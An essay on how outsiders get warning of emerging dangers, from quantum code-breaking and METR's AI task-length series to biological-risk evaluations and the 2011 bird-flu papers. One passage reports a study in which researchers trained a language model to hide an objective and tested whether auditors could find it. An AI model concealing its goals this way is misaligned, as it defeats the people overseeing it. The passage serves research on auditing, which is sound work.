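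Gidney expects the problem of qubit quality to be solved within five years. He treats quantity and speed as separate barriers, and the assumption that qubits double every year is generous. The repetition-code experiments went from 9 qubits to 59 in ten years, doubling roughly every three and a half years. In *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing*, Jaques (2025) noted that Google's processors grew from 72 qubits to 105 between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, processors would not reach the 20 million qubits then thought necessary to break RSA-2048 until 2088. If the number of qubits doubled every eighteen months, they would get there in 2052. He added that Google had improved much else about its processors in those two years, which a qubit count leaves out.

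According to Physics World, Google's researchers also warn against expecting gradual progress, because the field advances more by overcoming barriers to scaling than by steadily enlarging its processors. Aaronson agrees that the change will probably look sudden from outside if recent progress continues, though he thinks it will look continuous to anyone watching closely enough. He does not claim to know how long it will take.

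### Factoring records as milestones

In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) counted the entangling gates, which link two qubits and account for most of the resources a circuit needs. His circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405 of these gates, about 115 times as many as the 21 in the circuit for factoring 15. This difference helps explain why experimenters factored 15 in 2001 but nobody had properly factored 21 almost 25 years later. Many people judge quantum computers by the largest number they have factored, so the long gap can look like hardly any progress.

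The number 15 is exceptionally easy to factor with Shor's algorithm. The algorithm multiplies a stored number by a series of constants, each the square of the one before, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the number being factored. Starting from 2, the constants for 15 are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, so six of the eight steps disappear. The first step takes almost no work because the stored number always starts at 1. That leaves one multiplication by 4, which only moves the binary digits around because 15 is one less than a power of two. For 21, the constants are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on. None of them is 1, and multiplying by 4 takes 41 three-qubit gates instead of the two swaps needed for 15.

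A circuit with a hundred times more gates needs an error rate a hundred times lower. The likeliest way to get it is error correction, which might multiply the number of qubits by another hundred. Some groups have announced that they factored 21, but Gidney does not count their results, because as far as he knows they all simplified the circuit using information equivalent to the answer. (Critics have reproduced some of the larger "records" on a home computer from the 1980s.)

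Factoring is therefore a poor measure at this stage. Gidney would rather watch whether surface codes get more reliable as they get bigger, and whether builders solve the main scaling problems, such as replacing atoms that escape from an array while it is running. Aaronson suggests asking how accurate two-qubit gates are, how accurate they must be for error correction, and how many extra qubits error correction uses. Jaques wants to see surface-code error correction on something other than superconducting chips. He also warns against comparing logical qubit counts across companies, since several advertise logical qubits built with codes that will not scale well.

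Aaronson compares demanding a factoring record from quantum computers to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce at least a small nuclear explosion. Uranium below the critical mass does not produce even a small nuclear explosion. A better-informed person would have asked how much uranium-235 and plutonium the project had, how much a bomb needed, and how much the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge would make each month. Aaronson argues that quantum computers will factor no impressive numbers until error correction works, and that the numbers will then grow fast enough to astonish the doubters.

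One of his readers then asked how big the smallest explosion would be. Jaques's schedule, which assumes the number of qubits doubles every eighteen months, gives an indirect answer.

| Year | Expected milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | One small surface-code logical qubit (achieved) |
| 2027 | The basic operations for computing with logical qubits |
| 2032 | More logical qubits than 2025's machines had physical ones; 77 factored |
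| 2044 | Chemistry that ordinary computers cannot handle |
| 2049 | Factoring of numbers too large for today's ordinary computers |
| 2052 | RSA-2048 broken |

With a one-year lag and a three-year response, defenders who waited until a quantum computer beat ordinary ones at factoring would be a year late. When it reached that milestone, the machine would already have about a quarter of the qubits it needs for RSA-2048, leaving only two doublings, or three years. Factoring 77 would come twenty years ahead, so on this schedule it would be a good warning, equivalent to the small explosion in Aaronson's comparison. His comparison holds only if machines grow much faster than this once error correction works, or if the number of qubits required keeps falling. That number has fallen. Jaques assumed 20 million qubits, and a later estimate in 2025 of under one million removes more than four doublings,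 or over six years, from the schedule.

Sceptics take the lack of demonstrations as a sign of slow progress. One commenter on Aaronson's blog extrapolated from the factoring of 15 and 21 and offered a bet that no quantum computer would factor 100 before 2426. A more serious objection in the same thread was that the March 2026 papers had improved calculations but demonstrated no new experimental capability, and that coherence at scale, correlated noise and real-time decoding remained unsolved. Another reader imagined the Wright brothers publishing papers about how well an aeroplane would fly if somebody had a light enough engine.

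a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* makes a similar case from the side of an investor in cryptocurrencies, which would have to go through a difficult migration themselves. It argues that public progress does not support claims of a code-breaking machine before 2030, because no existing platform comes near the hundreds of thousands to millions of qubits required. Those figures are now too high for one of its own targets. It counts a machine as dangerous if it can break RSA-2048 or elliptic curve cryptography within about a month, and Oratomic's faster design would do the latter in ten days with 26,000 qubits. Nobody has built that either, of course.

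Aaronson replies that anyone who expects the field to stall before full error correction on a few thousand qubits should be able to name the obstacle. Several companies have programmable machines with hundreds of qubits and two-qubit gates that are about 99.9% accurate, and these machines behave as the theory predicts.

The sceptics are right that estimating the resources a quantum computer would need is different from building one. But the failure to factor 21 on a quantum computer is weak evidence of slow progress, because it would not have happened by now even if progress were fast. A missed milestone is informative only if the optimists expected it to be reached by then. If nobody can compute reliably with surface-code logical qubits by the end of the decade, that will be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than the failure to factor 21.

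### What long and short gaps do to defenders

The long gap after Shor's algorithm gave cryptographers time to design and test replacements, including eight years for NIST's selection process. It also made the threat easy to ignore. Valsorda recalls the joke that quantum computers had been ten years away for thirty years, and says it is no longer true because the estimates have begun to change.

His own plans show the risk of relying on a distant deadline. He had drafted an article advising engineers to deploy post-quantum key exchange at once but take their time over signatures, since the new signatures are much larger and many protocols would benefit from a redesign. He abandoned it in April 2026. He now thinks that a deadline of 2029 instead of 2035 means engineers have to put the large signatures into protocols designed for small ones. Some hardware may not be ready in time. He had heard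 of no progress in replacing the keys built into the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, and he no longer relies on them.

Long gaps also allow time for false alarms. Aaronson has spent twenty years arguing against exaggerated claims for quantum computers, especially in machine learning. When he told readers that code-breaking was serious and might come sooner than they expected, some of them dismissed that as marketing too. People who have heard many announcements that led to nothing learn to discount the next one, and they can't easily tell when one is different.

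Valsorda avoids this problem by asking whether anyone can be sure that no code-breaking quantum computer will exist in 2030, rather than when one is most likely to arrive. He does not see how a non-expert who has listened to the experts could put the chance below 1%. Cryptographers normally demand far better odds. A reviewer once objected to one of his designs because an attacker who did an enormous amount of work would have had a one in 537 million chance of succeeding. By that standard, acting on a warning that may prove false is justified, although it takes money and attention away from fixing flaws that attackers are exploiting today.

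Short gaps between milestones leave defenders too little time to respond. If the gap is no longer than the publication lag, the capability exists before outsiders hear of the milestone, and publication gives no warning. The repetition-code results come close to this. If Google had published each of them a year late, outsiders would have been reading about 300 milliseconds when the laboratory had already reached two hours. If the gap is longer than the lag but shorter than the lag and response time together, defenders cannot finish responding, but they can still use the warning to protect their most important systems first or switch off those they cannot repair.

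When the gap between a milestone and the danger is much shorter than the time defenders need to respond, publishing faster does little, because it can save at most the lag between a result and its publication. If the gap is six months and the response takes three years, even same-day publication leaves defenders two and a half years late. They have to act on an earlier milestone, which will be a less certain sign of the danger. If the response takes three years and the lag is one year, that milestone must come at least four years before the danger.

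### METR's task-length series

AI gives outsiders something closer to continuous measurement, because companies release new models to test every few months. The best-known series comes from METR, which measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

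chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, and *h* is called the model's 50% time horizon. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours will succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, and has nothing to do with how long the model runs. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

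When METR began publishing the series in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) kept that long-run figure but found a doubling time of only 89 days for models since 2024. Growth at that rate soon left the test with too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new suite took people eight hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeeded at almost everything in it.

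A saturated test still produces a number, but a very uncertain one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older ones. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

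The same thing happened to a second series, which measures the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its makers had forecast a horizon of about 30 minutes for the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, and this model could also do nearly all the tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an improved version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was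 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The six months between the notice and the new version were in effect a publication lag, though nobody was keeping anything secret. At the current rate, the horizon would have more than tripled in that time, and outsiders had no reliable way to see it.

METR still cannot easily score some tasks, and models do worse on those it has tried. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similar work, and METR's time horizon series provides little evidence about it because, although the tasks are hard enough, the answers are slow or difficult to check.

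The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present growth rate, that would move a warning by only about four months.

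Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder to achieve than others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in the series was therefore easy, which makes the recent growth more impressive than the straight line suggests.

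In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's series with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He found that at 80% reliability the extrapolated time horizons were 33 and 41 times too long, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. He was criticising a reconstruction from another capability index, not METR's own measurements, but METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. Which figure a monitor should use depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, much like the tasks in METR's suite, whereas running a research programme is closer to the messy work in Naam's data.

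Even a perfect series would not lengthen the time between milestones. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous when it can finish a task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is fifty times a working week, so getting there from a week takes between five and six doublings, or about twenty months at 3.6 months each. Defenders who needed three years would already be late. The working year is also only a guess, because no one has established what time horizon would make an AI model dangerous. By contrast, the size of an RSA-2048 key is fixed, so everyone knows what a quantum computer has to do to break it.

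## How outsiders check an estimate of risk

Outsiders need a way to decide whether to believe an estimate of risk, because an error of a factor of ten can move a warning by years. They can rerun the calculation, change its assumptions to see how far the answer moves, or try to refute it. To rerun it, they need the inputs and every step, preferably as working code. To change the assumptions, they need only know what the assumptions are and how the answer depends on each. To refute the estimate, they need a precise statement of the claim and the argument behind it, because the people who made a vague claim can reinterpret it when challenged.

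Published resource estimates for quantum computers usually allow outsiders to do at least some of this checking. The fastest atomic design for breaking RSA-2048 takes 97 days if the machine completes a round of error checks every millisecond. A reader who thinks five milliseconds is more realistic can multiply by five and get about sixteen months, without knowing anything about error-correcting codes.

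### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 a rerun weakened a suspicion, more than two decades old, about one of the most widely used standards in cryptography. NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures in 2000. Whoever picks a curve might pick one with a weakness that nobody else knows about. To guard against this, the standard derives each curve from a 20-byte seed using a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can start from a desired curve and work back to a seed. But a designer could still try an enormous number of seeds and keep one that produced a weak curve.

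The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that cryptographers had reason to be wary, because the agency planted a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story about the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could remember the exact sentence, and amateurs who searched for it never found it.

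Anthropic's researchers, working with Claude, found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the program took the generator's output twenty bytes at a time, tried each string as a seed, and threw it away if the resulting curve was invalid. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result within two days of receiving the claim.

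This test is about as strong as a check can be. Two years contain some 63 million seconds, and there are about 10^48 possible seeds, so a wrong explanation would have essentially no chance of reproducing even one seed by accident. Anyone with a computer can repeat the test without trusting Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA.

The result bears on the suspected backdoor because it limits the designer to tens of millions of starting times. A hidden weakness would have to be fairly common among curves to turn up in that many tries, and other mathematicians would probably have noticed a common weakness by now. The explanation still has a gap, because the program generates roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has not found the rule that eliminated the rest. However, a rule that discards half the candidates leaves little room to search for a rare flaw. Most researchers already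 trusted the curves, according to Anthropic, and the finding doesn't change what users should do. The NSA could have prevented the speculation by publishing a few lines of code in 2000.

### The numbers behind the factoring records

Sometimes the arithmetic is correct but the problem is badly chosen. Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus showed this in 2025 in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records*, for which they matched the published records using an old home computer, an abacus and a dog. The computer was a 1981 VIC-20, and the dog, Scribble, barked three times, which gave a correct factor of both 15 and 21.

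Their serious complaint was that experimenters pick numbers that are easy to factor, or use an ordinary computer to turn the problem into a much simpler one before the quantum device does anything. One group had reported factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number on a quantum machine. Its two primes were so alike that a simple search starting from the square root finds them. The trick is old. If the primes are *m* − *d* and *m* + *d*, their product is

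*N* = *m*² − *d*²

and when *d* is small, *m* is just above the square root of *N*. To factor 10,403, take the square root, which is a little under 102, and round up. Since 102² is 10,404, *d* must be 1, and the factors are 101 and 103. The method works equally well on numbers hundreds of digits long, provided that the primes are close enough together. Real RSA keys use primes chosen at random, which practically never are.

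Gutmann and Neuhaus could make this objection because the experimenters had published the numbers and the preparatory steps. Someone who had read only that a quantum computer had factored a 2,048-bit RSA number would have concluded that the encryption on most websites was no longer secure. Gutmann and Neuhaus proposed that future experimenters factor products of random primes that they do not know beforehand, which would make the check part of the experiment. Their result does not show when a real attack will come, since factoring records are a poor guide to whether one is near or far off.

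### Attempts at refutation

Cryptographers put more effort into refuting one another than people in most fields do. Several post-quantum systems depend on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, then at Tsinghua University, posted a paper with what appeared to be an efficient quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Eight days later he announced that one step contained an error he could not fix, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found.

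A similar episode in 2026 had a less clear outcome. Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, who devised the earlier quantum algorithm named after him, posted a draft describing a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Other researchers had already linked that problem to lattices, so a correct algorithm could have threatened the new standards. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) describes the exchange that followed. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved a theorem that obstructs the approach. They wrote that they knew of no repair that would meaningfully get round it, but they did not rule one out. Simon added a reply to the paper on 7 October and posted a revised version the next day. The theorem still stands, and neither side has described a practical attack on ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for key establishment.

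Both refutations depended on having the full argument. Wu and Vidick found a mistake in one step that a summary would have left out.

Failed attempts at refutation are harder to interpret, because critics can miss a flaw even when a design is public. The signature scheme HAWK, whose designers had published everything critics needed, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Mythos model then improved the best known attack on it in 60 hours of work, effectively halving the strength of its keys, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. After that, HAWK's developer withdrew it.

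### The lattice paper of November 2026

Anthropic's work on lattices shows how outsiders' opinions change once they can read a result instead of only hearing about it. Before publication, they had little more than a weekend of rumours. That weekend, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that its members come from universities, research institutions and industry and serve in a personal capacity. They review advances in code-breaking and advise on disclosure and helping affected organisations. Weis insisted that the group was independent of Anthropic and that nobody should read his post as a hint, but its timing added to the speculation. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase could tell its customers only that it had seen no specific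 information about an immediate threat.

The title leaked before the paper. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, posted a hash of it so that he could later prove he had known it. Hashes are hard to reverse, but a title is short and fairly predictable. Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. (Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it.)

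Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, published his interpretation of the result on Monday 30 November, knowing little more than its title. The title described a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and in the signature standard ML-DSA. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which keeps keys short. He wrote that if the result was correct, the problems behind these systems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and some of the main post-quantum systems were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He expected cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. In 2022 he had asked colleagues why they did not accept the larger keys in the first place, and he never got an answer that satisfied him.

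He said current encryption was in no immediate danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its hidden constants were apparently huge, and as far as he knew people did not use the new systems on their own. But he added that constants often improve.

"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the number of steps in an attack grows with the size of the problem. If an attack on a lattice with structure of degree *n* takes 2^*n* steps, the exponent doubles every time *n* doubles. If it takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, which equals 2^((log₂ *n*)²), the exponent grows far more slowly.

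| Degree *n* | Exponential cost, 2^*n* | Quasi-polynomial cost, *n*^(log₂ *n*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^100 |

These figures leave out every constant, and the constants turn out to decide the matter. At the standards' degree of 256, the formula taken literally gives 2^64 operations, which would be alarming, instead of the more than 2^1,000 that the Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated. Its members give the running time as

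*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where *k* is the rank, the number of structured pieces in the lattice, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. That factor multiplies the exponent. If it and the other constants come to 16, the 2^64 becomes 2^1,024. The standards reach their higher security levels by raising *k* and leaving *n* alone, so they grow in the direction in which the attack is weak.

The title mentioned "small rank" but not what happens as the rank rises. Once Aaronson had the paper, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He called the dependence on rank the most important new piece of information, and wrote that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve it. His first reading was right about the theory, but the practical question was now about the dependence on rank, which he could not see before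 he had the paper.

Others reached a view quickly. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), published that same evening in the United States, concluded that the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports the company's estimate that they would also need at least billions of logical qubits. By the following afternoon, Ryan (2026) had worked out which standards share the vulnerable structure, including a third one, FN-DSA, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. He advised anyone using them to do nothing for now, because the mistakes people make when they rush to replace keys were a bigger risk than the attacks. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its standards.

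The people who had read the text took about three days to agree that nothing in use was broken. That speed is partly misleading, because Anthropic had sent drafts to several members of the review group and to the US government on 16 November, and the paper stated that the attack was impractical, so everyone else had only to confirm that conclusion. The review group also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. Working out what the result means for the standards is harder, and Ryan expected it to take weeks or months.

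The papers also contained good news. Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices using quantum ones. Other results in the release strengthened the theoretical support for unstructured lattices, and the review group counted this as meaningful evidence for their security. Anthropic nevertheless said that its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen. Publication therefore gave outsiders reasons for both more and less confidence, and let organisations decide which alternatives to prepare. Outsiders could do none of this with the separate weaknesses in existing cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later, because the companies did not publish the methods.

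Access to the text of published research may help outside monitors less as AI writes more of that text. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with certificates that a proof-checking program had verified. Aaronson (2026) noted at the time that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the problem that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked on for much of her career, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but a monitor who wants to know whether an attack could be carried out with fewer resources has to understand why the attack works, or rely on a model for that analysis.

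### Evaluations of biological risk

Outsiders are much less able to check an AI company's claim that its model would or would not help someone make a biological weapon. Developers test models by asking them about laboratory work, having specialists probe them, and running uplift trials, in which some people plan a task with the model's help and others without it. They publish a summary when they release the model, but usually withhold the questions, the answers and part of the scoring.

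Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, shows how far a reader can check an estimate of risk. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times, concluded that it could not rule out that the model would help novices dangerously, and released it with stricter safeguards.

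An outsider can divide 63 by 25 and confirm the ratio. The company also printed a margin of 13 percentage points on each score, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). The trial is therefore compatible with either a modest effect or a very large one. A monitor most wants to know whether a plan that scores 63% would bring its author much closer to a weapon than one that scores 25%, but outsiders can't tell, because that depends on the marking scheme and the plans themselves.

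Critics complain that companies draw conclusions that their published results do not support. Late in 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti examined OpenAI's finding that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. On one test the model had done about as well as experts. On another OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. On a third the model did worse than the experts, but the experts had tools that the model lacked. Righetti concluded only that these tests could not show that the model was safe; he did not conclude that it was dangerous. He could check this much partly because an outside laboratory had designed one of the tests and published how people performed on it.

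Developers have decent reasons to withhold their test questions. A good question about growing a virus reveals which steps are hard, and the marking scheme contains the answers. Published questions also end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has memorised them. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, addresses both problems by reporting its method and scores while restricting access to its 322 questions. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test. Outsiders can compare models' scores, and other developers can run the test, without the questions being posted online.

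Neither reason applies to everything that companies leave out. Knowing the size of a control group, or that the testers had a week with an unfinished version of the model, does not teach anyone to make a pathogen.

### Standards for reporting

STREAM is a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations by Tegan McCaslin, Righetti and other colleagues. It is meant to distinguish dangerous details from those that are merely unpublished. Under it, a developer would explain which threat a test relates to, what score would cause concern, how the testers built and marked the test, which version of the model they used, and how hard they tried to get its best performance. The developer would also give human scores for comparison and explain how the results led to the conclusion.

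Each item lets readers check something specific. If a company tested a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, a low score may reflect the refusals and reveal little about what the model knows. If the company states in advance what score would be worrying, it cannot easily change that threshold after seeing the result. Readers could have used the human scores to settle one of Righetti's objections immediately.

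STREAM covers reporting and does not certify that a test is good. A developer could follow every item while describing an easy test that provides no evidence about real weapons work. Critics could then see that the test was easy, and making such flaws visible is STREAM's main purpose.

Companies follow such standards voluntarily, and current practice is weak. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, compared seven leading developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. Its reviewers also found that companies seldom explained how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. California's transparency law lets large developers redact the documents they have to publish if this protects trade secrets or public safety. They must keep the full version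 for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, so outsiders at least know where information is missing.

### Confidential review

Even if the public can't see the questions, a few trusted people might be able to. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, as do private evaluators. The value of their assessments depends on how much they can examine, what they may publish, and whether anyone can catch their mistakes.

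Outsiders' access varies, and is sometimes very good. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the British institute unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with versions of its systems with some protections switched off. The institute's staff sent back more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, some of which led to fixes. Publication could not have achieved this safely, because a full description of the safeguards would also have helped people trying to get past them.

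But companies decide whether and when to grant access. Google gave the British institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public in 2025, and sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a promise. Testing at that stage can still find a danger, but users already have the model.

Evaluators are also limited in what they can publish. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 drew on the model's written reasoning and on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could allow for it. Epoch AI, which builds tests of mathematical ability, handled a similar arrangement worse. OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch's contract kept it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until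 around the time OpenAI announced an impressive score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it either. There was no sign that OpenAI had cheated, but outsiders needed to know about its involvement to judge the score properly.

Government institutes have less reason to please the companies, though they depend on them for access. The British institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare models for its tests. An outsider who doubts a company's withheld evaluation therefore has to trust another withheld one. Two bodies that work separately and agree are more convincing than one, but their agreement means less if they share questions or contractors.

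The Cryptography Incident Review Group also reviewed the lattice papers in confidence, and its formal guarantees were no better. Otto observed that the group's website gave no rules at launch for choosing cases or publishing findings. An employee of the company whose work the group was about to assess had announced the group's launch. The weak guarantees mattered little because the papers came out on the same day as the assessment, so a cryptographer who thinks the group's cost estimate is wrong can calculate another. Reviewers of biological evaluations will rarely be able to give outsiders what they need to do the same.

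One way to test reviewers is to give them a problem with a known answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it. Pre-release evaluators usually have access closer to the fourth team's.

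## How published findings tell surveillance what to look for

A monitor has to know what a danger looks like to catch it in the field. A flu sample or an order for synthetic DNA can contain thousands of genetic letters, and only research on the danger can show which ones matter. Suppose that one in every thousand flu viruses collected from poultry is becoming dangerous to people. A laboratory that sequences a thousand of them without knowing what to look for can't tell which one is dangerous. If researchers have found a feature that 90% of the dangerous viruses share and only 1% of the harmless ones do, the laboratory can narrow the thousand down to about eleven, with a 90% chance that the dangerous one is among them. If only one harmless virus in 10,000 has the feature, the laboratory will usually have just one virus to examine.

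A list of such features would also interest someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus. In 2011 this problem led to the best-known dispute over publishing biology research.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the World Health Organization's count of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The virus had never spread reliably from person to person, and some scientists doubted that it could. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made it spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

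*Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work*, Butler's January 2012 report for *Nature*, reports that five mutations were enough. All five had already appeared in wild viruses, though never together. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. His group altered the H5N1 surface protein and put it on a virus from the 2009 human pandemic.

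The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011, according to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012), which had approved the 1918 flu paper six years earlier. In December the board advised against publishing the details, and the US government asked both journals to print only the broad conclusions. Officials feared that someone would use the methods to cause harm, or that more laboratories would make such viruses and one would escape. The journals and the authors agreed, provided that somebody set up a system to give the details to flu researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in making new strains of this kind.

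Nobody managed to set up the system. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu researchers, supported publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier also explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, correcting an alarming impression from the early news reports.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse that threatened public health, and it cited new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could improve international surveillance.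 It did not say what the evidence was, so outsiders could not check one of the main arguments for publication. Kawaoka's own explanation, in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, was that his group had been able to show the board how few further changes the circulating viruses needed.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, and *Science* published his paper in June. One paper appeared about seven months after submission and the other about eight. Ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time anyway.

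The delay affected some of the people best placed to use the results. In March 2012 Jeremy Farrar, who ran an Oxford University research unit in Ho Chi Minh City, wrote that scientists in countries where H5N1 was common were still waiting to learn what the mutations were (CIDRAP, *Experts call for overhaul of global flu surveillance*, 2012).

The pauses in research outlasted the dispute over the papers. The researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, until January 2013. In October 2014 the White House stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to the National Academies, officials were by then as worried about laboratory accidents as about deliberate misuse. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a pre-funding review of such proposals. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding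 for dangerous work of this type while officials wrote a new policy. Pausing research goes further than withholding a paper, because it prevents researchers from finding new warning signs. Supporters of the pauses would answer that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic that surveillance is meant to catch.

### Could anyone watch for the mutations?

Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that health authorities could look for the reported mutations in birds and other animals and act before a pandemic began. For that to work, somebody has to sample an infected animal, sequence the virus, do it quickly, and recognise the result. Roughly,

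chance of a timely warning = sampled × sequenced × fast enough × recognised

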